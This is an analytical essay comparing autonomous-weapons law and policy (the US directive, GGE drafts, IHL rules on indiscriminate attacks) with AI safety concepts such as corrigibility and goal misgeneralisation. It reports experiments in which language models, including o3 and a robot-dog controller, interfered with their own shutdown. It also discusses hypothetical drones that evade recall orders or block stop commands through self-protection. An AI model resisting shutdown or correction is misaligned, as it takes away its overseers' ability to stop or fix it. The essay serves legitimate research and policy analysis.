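US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 goes further than the GGE's drafts in one respect, because it links stopping to what commanders intended. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), a system must complete its engagements within a time frame, area and other constraints consistent with what its commanders and operators intend. If it cannot, it must terminate the engagement or get further operator input before continuing.

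If strong winds push the drone on the 20-kilometre road beyond its authorised stretch, the directive requires it to break off or ask, even if nobody has noticed the problem. If it has no link, it must break off because it cannot ask. The rule therefore works well when people lack the means to intervene and reasonably well when they lack the time. It is also firmer than the wording the United States proposed in Geneva, which listed both neutralising a weapon and intervening in its operation as measures to take "to the extent feasible".

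The directive also requires the interface between people and the weapon to give trained operators clear procedures for activating and deactivating system functions. AI-enabled weapons must also be consistent with the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, under which people should be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The non-binding 2023 Political Declaration on military AI repeats this idea. None of this obliges the Pentagon to keep an operator in contact with every autonomous weapon after launch, because the directive also allows for weapons that are not operator-supervised.

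The engagement rule has the same weakness against interference as Finland's onboard abort, because the weapon has to detect that it is outside its limits. Limits on time and position are easy to check with a clock and a satellite receiver. It is much harder for a weapon to detect that an engagement is no longer "consistent with commander and operator intentions". Carey's machine with the sign error would not detect any conflict, because it scores a terrible outcome as an excellent one. A drone with a similar error would rate its engagement as going well, so it would neither terminate the engagement nor request help.

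The directive addresses such faults mainly through testing. Systems must be robust enough to minimise failures that could lead to unintended engagements or, in the Congressional Research Service's wording, "to loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The Pentagon's concern in that last phrase is that an enemy might take over the weapon, whereas shutdown research deals with a weapon that nobody has taken over and that still does not stop.

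The Pentagon issued the directive in November 2012 and most recently updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. A working paper on target selection by Sari (2026) still cites the January 2023 version, which weakly suggests that no newer one had replaced it by then. Because the directive is internal policy, unlike a protocol, the Pentagon can also change it without the consent of any other state.

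### Jamming, capture and forged orders

Armed forces have a serious objection to a compulsory off switch. A link that lets a commander stop a weapon gives the enemy something to attack. The enemy can jam the link so the switch fails when the commander needs it. Worse, the enemy may capture a drone, study how it receives orders, and learn to send a stop order to all the others. A weapon that transmits to its operator may also reveal its position.

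Technical measures can address part of the objection. A drone can receive without transmitting, and designers can restrict the emergency channel to a single command that ends the attack. An enemy who broke into that channel could stop attacks but could not redirect the drone against its owners. Giving each drone a separate key would limit what an enemy could learn by capturing one. These measures cost money and do not make the channel unbreakable, but armies already accept similar costs for their other communications.

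Jamming is a harder problem because a designer has to choose in advance what the drone does when it loses contact. If it carries on, nobody can stop it, but if it aborts, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. China's delegate told the GGE that some small LAWS already deactivate automatically once they are disconnected.

A simple calculation shows when caution pays. Let q be the probability that the commander would have wanted to recall the drone, and suppose that a correct strike is worth 10, a wrong one costs 90, and an aborted mission is worth 0. Carrying on without contact is then worth

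10(1 − q) − 90q = 10 − 100q

which is positive only if q is below 10%. Ten minutes after launch, the commander's information is fresh and q may be 1%. After five hours it could easily be 30%, because vehicles have moved and units have surrendered. This favours a compromise in which the drone carries on for a short, fixed period after it loses contact and then aborts. An enemy would have to jam it for longer to defeat it, and a mistaken attack would become less likely. The numbers are invented, and a commander under heavy attack would choose others, but the objection becomes weaker the longer a weapon operates alone.

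A corrigible system accepts shutdown only from its authorised overseers, so a corrigible weapon has to reject stop orders forged by an enemy. Thorstad questions whether resisting shutdown is always undesirable, and a forged recall is a clear case where a weapon's owners would want it to resist. But letting software estimate whether each order is genuine also gives it a legitimate basis for disobeying.

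Suppose that in 1,000 missions commanders send 20 genuine recall orders and the enemy sends 100 convincing forgeries. An order that arrives then has a one in six chance (20/120) of being genuine. A drone programmed to weigh that chance against a promising target would usually keep going, ignoring genuine orders along with forged ones. If a cryptographic check stops all but one forgery in 1,000, an expected 0.1 forgeries get through, and an order that passes has a more than 99% chance (20/20.1) of being genuine.

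A component separate from the software that plans the attack should check whether a termination order is authentic, and the planning software should be unable to override an order that passes. A state could adopt this rule for purely military reasons, since it also protects the weapon against deception. The rule would remove one way the planning software could interfere with shutdown.

Türkiye's statement before the GGE adopted its report raises a similar difficulty. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye understood paragraph 36(d), on changes to mission parameters, as allowing autonomous functions within human-authorised limits, "including for self-protection and navigation". A drone that dodges anti-aircraft fire is protecting itself, but the same function would work against its owners if they lost contact with it and tried to neutralise it by force. Türkiye's understanding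 doesn't address that case, in which the drone would need some way to tell whose missile it was avoiding.

### Do current AI models resist shutdown?

There is already evidence that existing AI systems can interfere with shutdown. The best known comes from Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen language models a series of simple problems. Partway through, as Thorstad describes the set-up, the models learned that asking for the next problem would trigger their own shutdown. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

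In an early set of 100 runs, OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown seven times despite being instructed to allow it. Without that instruction, it resisted in 79 of 100 runs. Across the whole study of more than 100,000 runs, some models rarely or never resisted, while the highest rate for any combination of model and instructions was 97%. Small changes in wording had large effects. Models also obeyed the instruction to allow shutdown less often when it was in the developer's standing instructions than when it was in the user's message, although developers generally intend their standing instructions to carry more authority.

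Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind offered a less alarming explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). The models had conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and were not told which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda told the models that allowing the shutdown came first, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested, including o3. On this account, the models had misjudged what their users wanted and had no drive to keep running.

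Palisade responded by testing clearer instructions. Resistance fell sharply in most models but persisted in some, so ambiguity seems to explain much of the effect but probably not all of it. Ambiguity alone also does not easily explain a very high rate of resistance in one model when most others complied under the same instructions.

Thorstad, writing in June 2026, is cautious about how much Palisade's results show. The most striking figures come from one model, and Thorstad reads most of the results for the other twelve as possible evidence against widespread resistance. Thorstad also thinks it matters whether a model understood the request and the reasons for it. In Palisade's tests, the models had no evident reason to think that continuing with the problems would hurt anyone.

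In early 2026, Palisade moved from text to hardware by testing a robot dog controlled by a language model. A person pressed a physical stop button, and the model interfered with the shutdown in a minority of the trials with the real robot. There were few trials, and Palisade had designed the situation to see whether resistance would occur, so the rate is weak evidence of how robots behave in ordinary use. The trials do show that the behaviour can occur outside text exercises. The training that Cullen and colleagues tried in the same year made models less willing to give something up to influence when they stop, though only in written choices.

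None of these systems was a weapon, and developers have since replaced most of the models from the 2025 tests, so the percentages should not be applied to a drone of the late 2020s. Ambiguous instructions may explain the resistance, but that is less reassuring for weapons than for chatbots, because a soldier's orders often conflict in the same way. A soldier may be told to destroy a column, but also to break off if ordered. If a model can defeat a shutdown because nobody stated which instruction took priority, a weapon that relies on it needs that priority set before launch. The GGE's deactivation clause requires a means of stopping the weapon, but it does not require the weapon's software to rank a stop order above the mission.

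## Does a ban on learning beyond expectations address mistaken or changing goals?

A ban on learning in the field could keep some weapons' goals from changing after launch. It would do little about a weapon that learned the wrong goal during development, because that weapon can do harm without learning more. Diplomats have written two rules about learning. China's evolution criterion depends on how far a weapon's abilities grow beyond what people expected. The GGE's measure on mission parameters (paragraph 36(d) of the 2026 elements) depends on who changes the weapon's instructions.

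### Four things that "evolution" can mean

In China's definition, an evolving weapon learns autonomously "through interaction with the environment" and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations. The word "evolution" could refer to at least four things, which a drone hunting armoured vehicles can illustrate:

- Updating the model: the drone's software contains a trained model, a large set of numbers that turns camera images into decisions. The drone adjusts these numbers during or after a flight.
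- Adapting from memory or context: the numbers stay fixed, but the drone keeps notes, for instance that the tanks on one road are decoys, and acts on them later.
- Gaining new functions: engineers built the drone to search and strike, and it learns to direct other drones as well.
- Behaving unexpectedly with a fixed model: nothing in the drone changes, but it meets snow for the first time and attacks a snowplough.

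China's wording covers learning only when it expands what the weapon can do. If an update gradually erases the drone's ability to tell an ambulance from a troop carrier, the drone becomes more dangerous by losing a capability, which the wording does not cover. The wording also depends on people's expectations but doesn't specify whose. If a developer announced that a drone might learn almost anything, very little could exceed expectations, while a careful developer with precise expectations could breach the criterion more easily.

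The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 avoids this problem. Under it, the system must not be able to "significantly" modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". Machine learning is only an example, so a change that comes from the drone's notes counts as much as one from an updated model. Changes are also measured against instructions that a commander can write down, which are much easier to establish than an expectation.

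But the draft doesn't define mission parameters. They are probably the limits it lists elsewhere, such as the types of targets, the duration and the area. Suppose a commander restricts the drone to armoured vehicles, and an update then leads it to classify school buses as armoured vehicles. On a narrow reading, the drone hasn't modified its parameters, because its instruction is still to attack armoured vehicles, but on a broader reading it has, because it would now attack school buses too. Human Rights Watch described the measure as an assurance that only a human can change the system's "target and mission parameters", which fits the broader reading somewhat better. A government that wanted more latitude would prefer the narrow reading.

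| What happens | China's evolution criterion | GGE measure on mission parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The drone updates its model | Covered if its abilities grow beyond expectations | Covered if targets, area or time change significantly; doubtful if only target recognition changes |
| The drone adapts from memory or context | Probably covered, on the same condition | Covered on the same terms as an update |
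| The drone gains a new function | Covered if it learned the function itself and nobody expected this | Covered only if the function changes the mission parameters |
| A fixed model behaves unexpectedly | Not covered | Not covered |

The proposed ban would apply to a drone that met the evolution criterion only if the drone also had China's other four characteristics. The gap in the bottom row is more serious for AI safety, because a system can behave unexpectedly due to a cause that was present from the start.

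### A wrong goal that training hides

A system may learn a goal that produces the right behaviour throughout training but the wrong behaviour in new conditions. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Unlike in an ordinary malfunction, the system remains competent but pursues the wrong goal. In Carey's example, a sign error in the code made the machine score outcomes wrongly, whereas goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the designers reward exactly what they want.

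In the best-known demonstration, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2022) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so heading for the coin and heading for the end of the level earned the same reward. When the researchers then moved the coin, the agents still cleared the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Agents missed the coin much less often if the researchers had varied its position in even a small share of the training levels.

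Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a training method that would prevent this. In one of their simulated mazes, a mouse searches for cheese that is nearly always in the same corner. Ordinary training aims for a high average score, and the rare mazes with the cheese elsewhere have little effect on that average. If one maze in 1,000 is like this, a mouse that always runs to the corner can still get 99.9% of the best possible average.

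Their alternative uses regret, the difference between the agent's score in a maze and the best possible score there. A mouse that always runs to the corner has no regret in typical mazes but high regret in rare ones, so training that concentrates on high-regret mazes gives it more practice on the cases that expose the wrong goal. The researchers proved that, in their setting, a mouse that comes close to minimising its maximum regret cannot have misgeneralised, whereas one that comes close to the best average score can. In their experiments, the regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training but did not always succeed. These methods also need a simulator that can produce the cases that expose the wrong goal, and nobody can be sure of anticipating every situation a weapon might meet in a war.

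A ban on field learning would not have prevented the CoinRun or maze failures. The agents had acquired their goals in training, and their models did not change during testing. Similarly, if military trucks travelled in convoys and civilian trucks travelled alone in every training mission, a drone might learn to attack convoys. It would pass any test with the same pattern, fly with a frozen model, and comply with the measure on mission parameters, but it would still attack an aid convoy.

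The ban could even make such a fault last longer, since a drone that kept learning from its operators' corrections might unlearn its mistaken focus on convoys. A drone that learned from poor feedback could also get worse. The stronger reason for restricting field learning is that it stops a goal that was right at launch from drifting and keeps the deployed weapon the same as the one engineers tested.

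### Would predictability or explainability catch it?

Governments have also discussed requiring autonomous weapons to be predictable and explainable. Arthur Holland Michel's *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) examines these ideas for UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, and distinguishes two kinds of predictability. Technical predictability is whether a system performs as it did in testing or earlier use, and operational predictability is whether people can anticipate its individual actions. An autonomous drone can work perfectly and still take actions that are hard to anticipate, because what it does depends on what it encounters.

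The CoinRun agents show why a good test record isn't enough. They performed reliably while the coin stayed at the end of the level. Anyone who knew that an agent had learned to head for the end, whatever else was in the level, could have predicted that it would fail when the coin was moved. Knowing what an agent has learned is closer to explainability than to either sense of predictability.

The GGE went back and forth on these criteria in its drafts. The December 2025 version did not explicitly require predictability. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers noticed the omission in January and that one delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems. By July the draft required LAWS to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC argued that this requirement and the prohibition on effects that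 people cannot anticipate and limit together implemented the existing bans on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

Some delegations objected that these terms were not agreed in IHL and had no shared interpretation. In den Bosch kept the paragraph in his draft of 3 September but added explanations of the terms. According to that morning's United Nations transcript, he also replaced a duty to ensure that people understand a weapon with a duty to ensure that it can be understood, because understanding itself is difficult to guarantee. That afternoon, Chile regretted that explainability no longer had the same standing as the other three qualities, according to the United Nations transcript. A week later, in den Bosch presented the adopted report. According to the transcript of that meeting, the report's measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand how a LAWS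 is used and what it is likely to do in varying conditions.

A commander could meet that standard without knowing why a drone picks its targets. If the drone destroyed the right trucks in every trial, its effects would seem well understood, whether it had learned to attack military trucks or convoys. The weaker wording is defensible because engineers can't yet reliably establish what a large trained model has learned, and a strict rule might exclude most weapons that use one. But the delegates weakened the criterion most likely to expose a mistaken goal, and kept others that a weapon with such a goal could satisfy until conditions changed.

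### How much change is "significant"?

The mission-parameter measure is better suited to goals that change, though its effect depends heavily on how people interpret "significantly". Acheson reports that observers at the January consultation were uneasy about the word. They also pointed out that AI systems are updated continuously, and a few wanted the text to require new training and technical support after each modification. That requirement would be sensible even when people approve every update, because an operator who trained on the March version of a drone may misjudge what the June version will do.

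Small changes can also add up. If a drone extends its search area by 2% every day, no single extension looks significant, but the area doubles in 35 days. Whether the drone has broken the rule depends on which earlier area an inspector uses for comparison, the previous day's or the one a human last authorised, and the December draft does not specify this. In den Bosch later chose the word "material" because he found terms such as "substantially" unhelpfully ambiguous. "Material" is better because it directs attention to whether a change matters, but it still does not establish which earlier area to use.

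Deleting the qualifier would mean that a drone needed permission even to fly two minutes longer to get around a storm. A commander could avoid both problems by authorising a range. For example, the drone could search between 20 and 25 kilometres of road without further permission, but would need a human decision to go further. Nobody would have to judge whether an extension was significant, and daily increases could not take the drone past 25 kilometres without that decision.

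Armed forces have good reasons to want weapons that adapt. China's paper treats unexpected learning as a mark of an unacceptable weapon, but it also describes better survivability and better adaptability to a "complex dynamic environment" as main purposes of autonomy. As an enemy changes its camouflage and puts out decoys, a model that never changes will gradually become less accurate, which can endanger civilians as well as the mission. But much of the adaptation can wait until a drone has landed, when engineers can retrain the model on new images, test it and approve it for the next flight. The difficult case is a drone that has to adapt during a flight while an enemy is jamming its link.

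The United States doubted that the measure was always needed to comply with the rules on attacks, according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. Its doubt is plausible for a weapon confined to a stretch of sea with no civilian ships, where even a large change in its targets might harm no civilians, but much less plausible for a drone over a busy road.

### Türkiye's understanding of paragraph 36(d)

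An earlier draft applied the measure only to systems "while active in an operational context". In den Bosch removed the phrase, explaining that changes a system initiates by itself are undesirable whether or not it is in operation. Türkiye asked him to restore it, arguing that people would otherwise have to authorise changes throughout a weapon's life. It said this would affect systems that need to finish their mission or defend themselves without a communications link during jamming or a cyberattack. This argument does not support the request well, because jamming and cyberattacks are most likely during operations, when the measure would still have required authorisation even with the phrase restored.

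Türkiye's alternative wording suited its purpose better. It would have allowed a substantial modification if a human authorised either the change or "the subsequent use of the modified system". This could be a sound rule for a drone that learns between flights, because an officer could approve the new version before it takes off again. But Türkiye wanted the wording to help when communications fail, and nobody can approve a new version over a jammed link. The officer would have to approve it before the flight, when the new version did not exist yet.

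Türkiye recorded a narrower understanding before the group adopted its report. In the United Nations transcript, it covers only functions, such as self-protection and navigation, that stay within mission parameters a human has already authorised. In den Bosch agreed to put the statement on record, and no other delegation spoke to support or dispute it. The statement is therefore evidence of how Türkiye reads the paragraph, but much weaker evidence of how the group reads it.

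Most of this reading is hard to fault, since a drone that flies around a hill has not changed its mission. Self-protection is more difficult, and not only because a drone might dodge its owners' missiles. To protect itself from a cyberattack, a drone might switch off its receiver, change frequency or reject commands that look abnormal. Any of these could block a genuine stop order. Since a human had authorised self-protection in advance, the drone would have modified nothing and would still comply with paragraph 36(d).

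Shutdown researchers usually treat self-protection as an unwanted by-product of some other goal. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, might resist being switched off because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. The drone's designers would instead build in self-protection deliberately. The drone would not have to work out that staying on helps its mission, because its software would already contain instructions for keeping intruders out. Those instructions might not distinguish an intruder from a commander whose order arrives at an unexpected time.

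Careful authorisation could prevent most of the conflict. For example, a commander might let the drone switch off its receiver during a cyberattack, but require the drone to switch it back on within 90 seconds. If the commander's transmitter keeps repeating the stop order, the order would arrive at most 90 seconds late. A drone flying at 50 metres a second would cover 4.5 kilometres in that time, so the commander would know roughly how far it might fly before receiving the order. The authorisation could also state that a verified stop order ends all self-protection.

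If states counted these conditions as mission parameters, paragraph 36(d) would also bar the drone from relaxing them by itself. Türkiye's understanding is compatible with this, because it lets people set the parameters. However, neither that understanding nor the December draft of the measure requires anyone to give stop orders priority.

### Who is allowed to change the goal?

The mission-parameter measure restricts the changes that a weapon makes to itself. Corrigibility also requires a system to accept changes from its authorised overseers, and a weapon can comply with the measure without meeting this requirement at all. For example, if a manufacturer seals a drone's instructions at launch so that neither the drone nor its commander can alter them, the drone can't modify its mission parameters, but the commander can't send it to a different road either. A deactivation command would let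 the commander end the mission but not correct it.

For a drone that plans, the two requirements can conflict. Soares and colleagues described how an agent can have a reason to stop its programmers from replacing its goal. Such an agent usually has the same reason not to replace the goal itself, since a later version with different aims would do less to achieve the present ones. It might therefore follow the states' rule without any enforcement and also resist correction. If the drone that learned to attack convoys were an agent of this kind, its goal would not drift and an inspector would find no self-modification, but the drone would have a reason to obstruct the retraining that could correct its goal.

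A rule that covered both directions would also require that authorised people be able to change the mission parameters and that the weapon follow the change. Even this would not correct a misgeneralised goal if "mission parameters" meant only the written instructions. The commander of the convoy-hunting drone could change the road, the hours and the permitted types of vehicle, and the drone would still look for convoys. Engineers would have to change the model to correct it, so the rule would have to cover changes to the model too.

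## Do indiscriminate effects have a counterpart in AI alignment?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue intended goals. Two of its ideas, harmful side effects and badly specified objectives, overlap only partly with the legal idea of an indiscriminate attack. Suppose the drone that learned to attack convoys destroys a line of aid trucks. An AI safety researcher would blame the drone's goal, and a lawyer might call the strike indiscriminate. But the lawyer could say the same of a drone that pursued exactly the goal its designers intended.

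### What makes an attack indiscriminate

The legal test is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 51(4), which Crimes of War's *Art 51* reproduces, an attack is indiscriminate in any of three cases:

- The attackers do not direct it at a specific military objective.
- They use a weapon or method that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.
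- They use a weapon or method whose effects nobody can limit as the law requires.

A crew that drops bombs through cloud without knowing what is below has not directed its attack at anything. If a rocket may land anywhere within three kilometres of its aim point, nobody can direct it at a barracks in a city. The ICRC's *Definition of Indiscriminate Attacks* takes its example of effects that escape control from a US Air Force pamphlet, which describes a biological weapon aimed at a military base whose disease can spread to civilians. The ICRC's *Indiscriminate attacks* also counts a bombardment as indiscriminate if it treats several clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target.

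The rule on limiting effects is the vaguest. The ICRC concedes that the reasoning behind it "begs the question" of what the limits are, but finds that state practice points to a ban on effects that people cannot control in time and space. The ICRC (2020) still calls the prohibitions absolute, so an army can't excuse an indiscriminate attack by arguing that a more careful one was not feasible.

The ICRC considers the definition customary law, which binds states whether or not they joined the treaty, and found no official practice against it. France cast the only vote against Article 51, arguing that the complexity of this part could hamper defence against an invader, but later ratified the treaty without a reservation to it. Türkiye, which is not a party to the treaty, said that accepting the wording of the GGE's prohibitions did not mean accepting them as settled customary law, according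 to the United Nations transcript of 4 September 2026.

### An unlawful weapon and an unlawful use

Some weapons are indiscriminate by nature, while others are lawful but used indiscriminately. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) holds that a weapon must be capable of lawful use in all the normal or expected circumstances of its use. A government could argue for a less demanding reading, in which a weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if nobody could ever use it lawfully. Under that reading, a weapon that could be used lawfully only in an empty desert might still be allowed.

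A lawful weapon can still be used in an unlawful attack. The ICRC gives the example of a weapon that engages a certain type of troop carrier. Activating it would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger a strike, or if the commander did not know what else might trigger it. On this view, the commander's ignorance makes the attack indiscriminate even if the weapon happens to hit only troop carriers.

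The ICRC argues that an attack by an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates it, because nobody makes a legal assessment after that. The commander therefore has to consider every strike the weapon might make, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC acknowledges that others disagree about when an attack begins.

The test therefore doesn't depend on results alone. Townley, in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future*, notes that civil society groups and the United Nations often lack access to internal targeting data, so they frequently judge attacks by their effects. A burnt-out bus is evidence of an indiscriminate attack but doesn't prove one, because a careful attack can also go wrong.

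### Does an obedient weapon discriminate?

A weapon's ability to discriminate between targets and its response to a stop command are separate properties. The table gives an example of each combination. The ICRC discusses all four kinds of target or weapon, but the stopping behaviour of the underwater drone and the truck-hunting munition is invented.

| | Stops when ordered | Does not stop when ordered |
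|---|---|---|
| Discriminates | A ship's close-in gun that fires at incoming missiles while an operator watches and can cancel | An underwater drone that recognises one type of enemy submarine, but stays too deep to receive recall orders |
| Does not discriminate | A munition that attacks utility trucks of a shape both soldiers and civilians drive, and that turns back on command | An anti-personnel mine |

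The truck-hunting munition shows that obedience is not enough to prevent indiscriminate effects. If 100 trucks had the right shape but only ten carried soldiers, munitions that attacked every truck would hit civilians in 90% of strikes. An operator who caught four out of five mistakes, and never stopped a correct strike, would still let through 18 strikes on civilians and ten on soldiers. About 64% of the remaining strikes would hit civilians, even though the munitions obeyed every order.

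The underwater drone has the opposite fault, in that it attacks a military target but evades recall. Suppose a ceasefire begins and its owners try to recall it, but it has planned to stay deep because recalls reduce its score. If it then sinks an enemy submarine, it could restart the war, even though it has not mistaken a merchant ship for a warship.

The mine is indiscriminate and doesn't stop, but it has no receiver, so it doesn't evade orders as the drone does. A swarm that misidentified its targets and avoided recall orders would belong in the same cell as the mine, but it would worry a safety researcher much more.

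### How China's wording differs from the legal test

China's definition covers only weapons that kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets". The legal test is wider in at least three ways.

First, a weapon with a crude target filter, like the learning swarm's, can fall outside China's wording and still be prohibited by law. Second, China's wording describes how the device carries out its mission, while the law also covers effects that spread afterwards. A drone that released a disease only over military bases would be choosing its targets, but nobody could limit the effects. The phrase "indiscriminate effects" in China's 2018 version was closer to the law on this point. Third, the law protects civilian objects as well as people, so a weapon that wrecked water pumps and injured nobody could break it.

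Existing law almost certainly already forbids the use of any weapon with all five characteristics, since such a weapon would kill regardless of target. The proposed ban might make that clearer, but it would add little else unless it also covered development or possession, which China's paper leaves open.

China took the ordinary law into account by requiring acceptable weapons to comply with it. It also argued that autonomy in some steps of an attack does not necessarily cause indiscriminate effects, and that general prohibitions could therefore undermine legitimate defence. This is a fair argument against banning all autonomy, but it doesn't explain why an indiscriminate weapon must also be unstoppable and capable of learning before the new ban applies.

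### Side effects and badly specified objectives

In alignment research, a harmful side effect is damage a system causes because its objective gives no weight to what it damages. A robot rewarded only for carrying a box across a room quickly may knock over a vase on the way. Its objective is badly specified because it rewards something other than what the designers wanted. This fault differs from the misgeneralised goals in the CoinRun experiment, where the reward was right in training but the agents learned a different goal from it.

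The truck-hunting munition has a badly specified objective, because its designers wanted it to attack enemy soldiers' trucks but programmed it to attack anything shaped like a truck. The ICRC describes a harder version of this problem with weapons that target people. To a weapon that has only sensor readings, a soldier who puts down a rifle and raises both hands may look much like one who is about to shoulder a rifle. The first soldier is surrendering, so attacking them is illegal. A weapon told to attack "soldiers" would be following its instructions if it attacked both, but those instructions leave out an exception that the law requires.

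Side effects resemble the rule on proportionality. Suppose a drone's software scores 10 for destroying a missile launcher. An immediate attack has a 90% chance of success, but four people waiting at a bus stop would probably die. An attack after the bus has left has an 80% chance and would harm nobody. If the objective ignores civilians, the immediate attack scores 9 and the later one scores 8, so the drone attacks at once. Researchers might add a penalty λ for each expected civilian death:

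score of attacking at once = 9 − 4λ

The drone now waits if λ is greater than 0.25. But if the launcher were worth 100, the two attacks would score 90 − 4λ and 80, and the drone would wait only if λ were greater than 2.5. Setting λ to 1 would therefore protect the people at the bus stop in the first case but not when the launcher is worth 100.

Proportionality also compares expected civilian harm with military advantage, although a person has to make the comparison and the law sets no value for λ. But no amount of military advantage makes an indiscriminate attack lawful. The ranked aims in Nayebi's corrigible agent are closer to this ban, since the agent can't make up for breaking a higher aim by doing better at a lower one.

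The two ideas also cover different kinds of damage. Designers can count any unwanted damage as a side effect, including damage to their own army's fuel depot, whereas the law on indiscriminate attacks protects civilians and civilian objects. A drone that burned down the depot would be badly designed, but this alone would not make the attack indiscriminate.

### Misuse and misalignment

The analogy with misalignment fails when a weapon does exactly what its user wants. Suppose a commander orders a drone to destroy every vehicle leaving a town, and it does. This is misuse, because a person has used an obedient system to cause harm. It would be misalignment if the commander had told the drone to attack only tanks and it had destroyed every vehicle because it had learned a different goal.

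Both drones would cause the same destruction on the road, but the remedies are different. Engineers could retrain the misaligned drone. Retraining wouldn't help with the obedient one, because its goal already matches the commander's. Corrigibility wouldn't help either, because a corrigible drone accepts orders from its authorised overseers, including the harmful order in this case.

Many indiscriminate attacks would fall between these cases. A commander in a hurry might activate the truck-hunting munition without checking who uses the road. The commander doesn't want to kill civilians, and the munition works as designed. In alignment terms, the target profile poorly specifies what the commander wants, but the attack is legally indiscriminate because of what the commander could expect or failed to find out.

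The weapon's goals are not part of the legal test. The ICRC argues that a human always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack, even if people describe the weapon as deciding. A drone's misaligned goal is still relevant as a fact about the weapon, much like a bent gunsight, because it affects which strikes the commander should expect and whether anyone can direct the drone at a lawful target.

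### Effects that people cannot anticipate and limit

The best argument for a closer link relies on the second prohibition in the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, which bars the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. The argument is that if nobody knows what goal a weapon has learned, nobody can tell what it will attack, so using it is unlawful. Unlike the measure on changes to mission parameters, this rule could cover a weapon with a fixed model that learned the wrong goal before launch.

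The ICRC makes a large part of this argument without using alignment terms. It says that using a weapon whose output people cannot understand, predict or explain is like "blind firing". It is especially concerned about machine learning that changes a weapon during an attack, and about swarms whose combined behaviour can be predicted only as a set of probabilities. It concludes that weapons that learn during an attack would probably be indiscriminate by nature.

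Shells also land according to probabilities, but gunners know roughly how far their shells scatter because the same physics applies on the firing range and on the battlefield. The ICRC's concern is therefore stronger when nobody knows the probabilities for the place where the swarm will fight. The wording of the prohibition has a firmer legal basis than the separate requirement of predictability in the GGE's 2026 draft report. At the GGE's final session, the United Kingdom said that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, according to a United Nations transcript.

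The argument works less well for a fault that nobody suspects. Suppose the convoy-hunting drone completes 1,000 trials without a wrong strike. If the war resembles the trials, its commander can be about 95% confident that fewer than 0.3% of its strikes will be wrong. The trials contained no aid convoys, so this confidence is misplaced, but the commander may have no reason to know that. Townley discusses the history of these rules in the context of a debate about objective and subjective standards. Using the drone may have been unlawful from the start if the test is whether anyone could have anticipated the effects, but lawful until it first struck an aid convoy if the test is what the commander could reasonably have known.

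A weapon can also comply with the rule while being misaligned. If its owners know that the underwater drone evades recall orders, they can compensate by giving it a small battery and deploying it in a stretch of sea with no similar submarines from other countries. A researcher would still say the drone fails at the most basic part of corrigibility.

The connection to alignment is closer when a weapon's limits depend on its own software. A small battery limits a drone whatever its goal is. A geofence is a boundary, set in software, that the drone is supposed to stay inside. It works only if the drone's planning software cannot change the boundary or report a false position. If the planning software can do either, the commander can't rely on the geofence without knowing whether the drone's goals give it a reason to cross the boundary, so complying with the rule would require some understanding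 of the drone's alignment.

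## Does requiring human control amount to requiring corrigibility?

A government can require human control over a weapon without requiring the weapon to be corrigible. An officer can control a simple mine fairly well by choosing where to lay it and how long it stays active, even though the mine can't take orders. A drone that obeys every order can still be out of control if its operator doesn't notice that it has picked the wrong target. Corrigibility is a property of the machine, whereas human control also depends on the machine's users and the circumstances of use.

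### How the wording changed between 2013 and 2026

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 and wanted such control over each individual attack. *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, written for the UN by Christof Heyns the same year, contains two reasons for such a demand. Armed robots might be unacceptable because nobody could devise an adequate system of legal accountability for them, and because robots should not have the power of life and death.

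Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) noted that the phrase "meaningful human control" let diplomats discuss what people must do without first agreeing where automation ends and autonomy begins. They also called it a placeholder that needed more precise contents. But "meaningful" did exclude control that exists only in name. In a statement to the GGE, the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP (2024)) warned that "nominal" control could make a weapon look lawful without working as a failsafe. The Centre wanted the person in control to understand the context and have the mental and physical capacity to question what the system suggests or does.

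The GGE's drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. This is reasonable insofar as a ship's defensive gun and a drone searching a road for six hours need different kinds of control. But "context-appropriate" sets no minimum, so a government could argue that very little control is appropriate in some contexts. Human Rights Watch (2025) accepted that absolute human control isn't required, but found it hard to say whether indirect control would be enough without definitions of "direct" and "indirect". Delegates were still debating what the whole phrase meant that September, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025).

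The change in the phrase's legal role probably weakened the requirement more than the change of adjective did. According to Digital Watch's summary, an earlier version of the rolling text prohibited the use of LAWS that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. In the GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025, the absence of human control was no longer by itself a ground for prohibition.

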